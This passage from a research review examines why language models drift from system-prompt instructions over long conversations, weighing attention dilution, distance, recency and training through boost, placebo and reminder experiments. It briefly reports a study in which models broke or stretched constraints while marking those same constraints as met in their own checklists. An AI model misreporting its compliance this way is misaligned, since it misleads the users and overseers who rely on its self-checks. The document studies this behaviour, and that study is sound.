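| End of training | 0.65 | 0.25 | −0.01 |

When the text is ten times as long, 22% of the trace remains in the fully trained model without a boost, and 56% remains with the same boost in every head. With the fitted boosts, the trace doesn't shrink at all. Xiang concludes that dilution is necessary for the fading in these networks.

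That conclusion is too strong. Adding to the prompt's logits makes up for a loss of attention whatever its cause. If rotary encoding had lowered those logits by 2, or if later text had started to match the queries better, a boost of 2 would cancel that loss just as well. The boost also acts at every later position, so the tokens in between take in more of the prompt and relay more of it. The experiment shows that enough attention preserves the prompt's influence, but not which process had weakened it.

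The fitted boosts are especially hard to interpret because they raised the model's perplexity by 140% to 376%, so it was no longer working normally. The fitting also failed in the trained model, where attention to the prompt kept falling in most heads.

### The placebo boost

A boost might preserve the trace just by disturbing the model. To check this, Xiang gave an equally strong boost to a prompt-length stretch of text right after the prompt. The table compares the two boosts in trained Pythia-160m.

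| Strength $s$ | $\alpha$ in layer 6, prompt boost | $\alpha$ in layer 6, placebo | $\alpha$ in layer 11, prompt boost | $\alpha$ in layer 11, placebo | Perplexity, prompt boost | Perplexity, placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.65 | – | – |
| 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.64 | +0.7% | +0.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.63 | +2.6% | +1.3% |
| 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.59 | +7.1% | +4.2% |
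| 1 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.53 | +16.1% | +10.3% |

At half strength, the placebo hardly changed the fading in layer 11, while the prompt boost clearly slowed it, with a small drawback. This is good evidence that attention to the prompt itself made the difference. At full strength the contrast is weaker, since the placebo had almost half the prompt boost's effect in layer 6. According to Xiang, the text boosted in the placebo comes straight after the prompt and has already absorbed some of the prompt, so attending to that text also preserves the trace.

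How much perplexity rises depends on the text. These figures come from Wikipedia passages unrelated to the prompt, so attending to the prompt couldn't help the model predict them. In a small preliminary run on text the model had written from the prompt, the full boost raised perplexity by 8.3% and the placebo by 10.8%.

### Does the boost keep a model in French?

Xiang also tested behaviour, using chat models and the system prompt "answer only in French". In the first test, the model wrote a single reply of 2,048 tokens. A boost of $s = 0.5$ raised the share of replies written entirely in French from 31% to 94% in Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. For the 1.5B model, the share was 84% without a boost and between 94% and 100% with various boosts.

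As a side effect of the boost, the share of the 1.5B model's replies whose second half talked about the instruction rose from 19% to between 56% and 69%. Xiang forced every reply to the full length, so much of this text was filler that the model wrote after its story had ended. The large gain in the smaller model may also partly reflect how it behaves when it is kept from stopping.

For a second test, Xiang added boosts to the eight-turn conversations with an English-speaking user, who kept asking for the next chapter of a story. Xiang ran 32 conversations for each version of the boost and let replies end naturally. One kind of boost grew with context length, as in the formula above. The other stayed constant but had the same average size.

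| Boost | French in the last three replies | Conversations entirely in French |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81–87% | 78% |
| Growing, $s = 0.1$ | 90% | 84% |
| Constant, same average | 94% | 84% |
| Growing, $s = 0.25$ | 96% | 91% |
| Constant, same average | 94% | 88% |

(The range in the first row covers all the replies after the first.)

With 32 conversations, the gap between 78% and 91% amounts to four conversations. If the boost did nothing, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 30% of the time. Xiang calls these differences trends, not significant effects.

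The constant boost did about as well as the growing one. If dilution caused the drift, a constant boost should be too strong early and too weak later, so the model should slip into English more often towards the end. Xiang concludes that the boost helps by adding attention to the instruction, not by matching how much attention the instruction has lost.

However, eight turns are too few to tell the two boosts apart. With a 30-token prompt and $s = 0.25$, the growing boost rises from 0.58 to 1.15 as the context grows from 300 to 3,000 tokens. A constant boost of 0.86 stays within 0.3 of it, a small difference compared with the effect of having a boost at all.

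### Why a working boost doesn't identify the cause

A fix can work without reversing the cause of a problem. Suppose the prompt pushes the model towards French with a constant strength of 4, measured in log-odds. The English messages push the other way with a strength of 1 in round 1 and 3 in round 20, so the chance of a French reply falls from 95% to 73%. A boost that raises the prompt's push from 4 to 6 brings the chance back to 95%. Anyone who saw only that recovery could wrongly conclude that the prompt's push had weakened.

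Attention boosts also improve instruction following more generally. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) describes two such methods. PASTA lowers the weight of all other text in selected heads, while SpotLight raises the instruction's logits in every head just enough to give it a minimum share of attention. *Spotlight Your Instructions* (2025) reports that SpotLight consistently improved instruction following on four tasks, in seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. This is good evidence that more attention can improve adherence, but the extra attention might help whether or not attention to the instruction has fallen.

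A better test would measure whether the boost reduces the decline, not just whether it raises compliance. Even that comparison can mislead if it uses percentages. Suppose compliance falls from 80% in round 1 to 60% in round 20, and a boost adds the same amount to the log-odds in both rounds. If it raises compliance to 90% in round 1, it raises it to 77% in round 20. The decline shrinks from 20 points to 13, even though the boost helped no more in round 20 than in round 1. Comparing log-odds avoids this problem, at least when neither figure is close to 0% or 100%.

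If adjusting attention had only a weak effect on drift, that wouldn't rule it out as a cause. In experiments on harmful requests, *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) found that mild changes to important attention heads had weak and inconsistent effects, while switching those heads off had a much larger effect.

### Cutting and copying attention

Blocking attention to the prompt tests whether a model relies on it, without adding more attention than the model normally uses. Liu, Yan and colleagues ran this kind of experiment, but they blocked attention to the first word of a model's reasoning rather than to an instruction.

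Li, Li and colleagues blocked attention to Qwen3-14B's earlier replies. In one version, only the tokens of the final answer couldn't attend to a chosen reply. In the other, no later token could attend to it, so its information also couldn't reach the answer through the tokens in between. A system prompt can reach a new token by the same two routes, directly or through intermediate tokens.

In the main set of conversations, only the full block had a significant effect, and only in tasks that required commands to software tools. In a separate set, where the model described tables in words, both kinds of block changed the outcome. No single internal measure explained the influence of earlier replies across tasks, so one mechanism may not explain the influence of system prompts either.

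Usama and Chang designed a test that runs a model with a system prompt, then replaces the activity in some layers with activity from a run without one. They do this for the five layers that the prompt changes most and for the five it changes least, and compare how much code appears in the answers to ten programming questions. The method can locate layers that carry the prompt's effect, but the comparison is uneven. Replacing nearly identical activity can't change much, so the layers that the prompt changes most would usually have the larger effect. The test also replaces everything in a layer, so it can't isolate attention, and it covers only single questions, so it can't explain a decline over many rounds.

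*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) uses a more precise method. The researchers changed the model's answer by copying the output of earlier attention layers from a run with one prompt into a run with another. They recorded the attention patterns this produced in selected heads, then copied only those patterns into an untouched run. In a further test, they repeated the original change but kept the heads' patterns frozen. The patterns in a few "decision heads" accounted for a substantial part of the effect on the answer.

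Researchers could measure the share of attention each head gives the system prompt in round 1 and impose that share in round 20. They could also lower the share in round 1 to its round 20 level. If lost attention causes drift, the first change should restore adherence and the second should reduce it even without a long conversation. Boosting attention to the prompt is different because it can give the prompt more attention than it ever had.

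### Training as a rival cause

Li and colleagues proposed falling attention as a cause of drift, but they describe the fundamental cause as a mismatch between training and use. Models learn to continue text, or learn from feedback on single rounds of dialogue, and then have to hold open-ended conversations.

Dilution and a lack of training on long conversations can both contribute to drift. A prompt keeps its share of attention only if its logit advantage grows as the text gets longer. Some heads could learn to increase that advantage through training on long conversations, but short ones give little training in it. Dilution would then cause drift directly, and the model wouldn't have learned to offset it. If boosting attention to the prompt reduces drift, that result fits both explanations, since the boost provides the increase that the model hasn't learned to produce.

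Models may also not have learned to prioritize system text. A system rule would then be one request among many, and the number of competing requests would grow as the user asks for more. This explanation predicts drift in conversations where the user's requests conflict with the rule, but little drift in neutral ones.

Kruthof (2026) compared these two kinds of conversation in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, also circulated as *Models Recall What They Violate*. Seven models wrote a research proposal from a brief with fixed constraints, such as a budget limit, and revised it over six turns. In one version, the user just wrote "Continue." In the other, the user asked for more novelty, a stronger design or an extra component. Adherence was about 0.34 points lower on a 0-to-4 scale when the user made these requests, and controlling for the amount of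 text didn't change this.

The timing also fits competing requests better than a gradual loss of attention. Kruthof followed two models turn by turn. In Gemini Flash-Lite, 88% of the fall in adherence between turns 1 and 5 came at turn 2, which contained the first demanding request. GPT-5.4 showed no such drop. The longest conversation filled only 6.3% of the model's context window.

Kruthof found 282 cases in which five commercial models stretched or broke a constraint. In up to 229 of them, the model's own final checklist included that constraint, and in 223 the model marked it as met. The constraint was therefore in recent text, and the model had used it to write the checklist, so distance from the original brief probably doesn't explain these failures.

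Models given identical requests differed greatly. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, 8% of GPT-5.4's proposals and 93% of Llama 3.3 70B's departed from a constraint that the model could still restate. The exact rates are uncertain, since a stricter judge put them at 42% and 96%, and Opus classed most departures as stretching a constraint rather than breaking it. But dilution alone doesn't explain such a gap in conversations this short. Differences in training are a more likely cause, although the study didn't test them.

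### What each cause predicts

The proposed causes imply different results when researchers change one part of a conversation. In this table, recency means the influence of what recent text says, including the model's own replies. Weak training covers both short training conversations and the lack of a learned priority for system text.

| Change | Dilution | Distance | Recency | Weak training | Has it been tried? |
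|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add neutral filler | Adherence falls slowly | Adherence falls, even if the model can't attend to the filler | Little change | Adherence falls beyond the lengths common in training | Partly |
| Repeat the prompt late | Adherence rises, wherever the copy goes | Adherence rises more the closer the copy is | Adherence rises until new text follows | Adherence rises if the model is used to following nearby instructions | Yes |
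| Renumber positions but keep the text | No change | Adherence rises if the prompt moves closer | Little change | Adherence rises if the new distances are more familiar | Yes, for finding facts |
| Rewrite recent replies at the same length | Little change | No change | Large change, towards what the new replies do | Large change if system text has no priority | Yes, but not for system prompts |

Neutral filler is hard to create. In Robinette and colleagues' trivia conversations, most of the inserted answers broke the early instruction, so they also served as bad examples. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a harsher test, with 12 facts or rules at the start and up to 200 turns of 400 to 800 words each. But some of that text conflicts with the original information, so the test mixes the effects of length and competition.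 *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) has a better design for separating them, which places maths problems among three kinds of filler (solved problems, unsolved problems and unrelated prose) at several context lengths. The same design would work for a system prompt.

Kruthof's "Continue." turns are close to neutral filler for instructions, but they still prompt the model to add to its proposal. Gamage's neutral material reproduced part of the effect of tool descriptions in one model and none in another. Neither result suggests that length by itself causes most of the drift, although both tests were short compared with the context windows of current models.

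Repeating the goal later in a conversation often helps. When Dongre and colleagues restated it at turns 4 and 7 of their customer-service conversations, the gap between the test models and GPT-4.1 fell by 6% to 12%, and a judge model's scores rose by 16% to 27%. In some models the gap fell straight after a reminder and then grew again, as we would expect from recency bias. The reminders didn't always help. In the rewriting task, they raised LLaMA-3.1-70B's estimated equilibrium slightly, from 14.8 to 15.7.

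Kruthof had the models review the brief after turns 2 and 4. The share of proposals that departed from a constraint fell from 55% to 36% in Qwen3-235B but barely changed in Llama 3.3 70B (93% to 92%) or Gemini Flash-Lite (76% to 72%). If models drifted only because the constraints were far away or had lost attention, all three should have improved clearly. In Llama and Gemini, the user's latest requests probably outweighed the constraints even when both were recent.

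These experiments can't separate the first three causes, because a late copy adds prompt tokens, shortens the distance and changes the recent text all at once. Putting the second copy directly after the first would help separate them. If dilution were the only cause, a second copy would have the same effect as adding 0.7 to the prompt's logits, wherever it was placed. For a 500-token prompt with a logit advantage of 3, followed by 20,000 other tokens, it would raise the prompt's share from 33% to 50%. If a late copy improves adherence much more than an early one, dilution can't be the only cause.

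Renumbering positions is the cleanest way to test whether distance matters. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, it helped models find facts, so distance may matter for system prompts too, though finding one fact is easier than applying a rule in every reply.

Rewriting replies has produced the largest effects. In Robinette and colleagues' experiment, the rewritten answers largely determined whether Llama 3 70B followed its early instructions. Those instructions were in a user message, so a model that has learned to strongly prioritize system text might resist bad examples better if the instructions were in the system prompt. Li, Li and colleagues measured task scores and found that replacing all the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged" rescued 51% of the conversations that had failed but spoiled 15% of those that had succeeded. Some of the rescues may be luck, because a failed conversation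 can succeed on a second try.

Even this test doesn't completely rule out falling attention as a cause. A reply that breaks the rule may draw more attention away from the prompt than one of the same length that follows it. To tell whether the bad reply causes drift through its content or by reducing attention to the prompt, researchers would have to rewrite the replies while holding the prompt's share of attention fixed.
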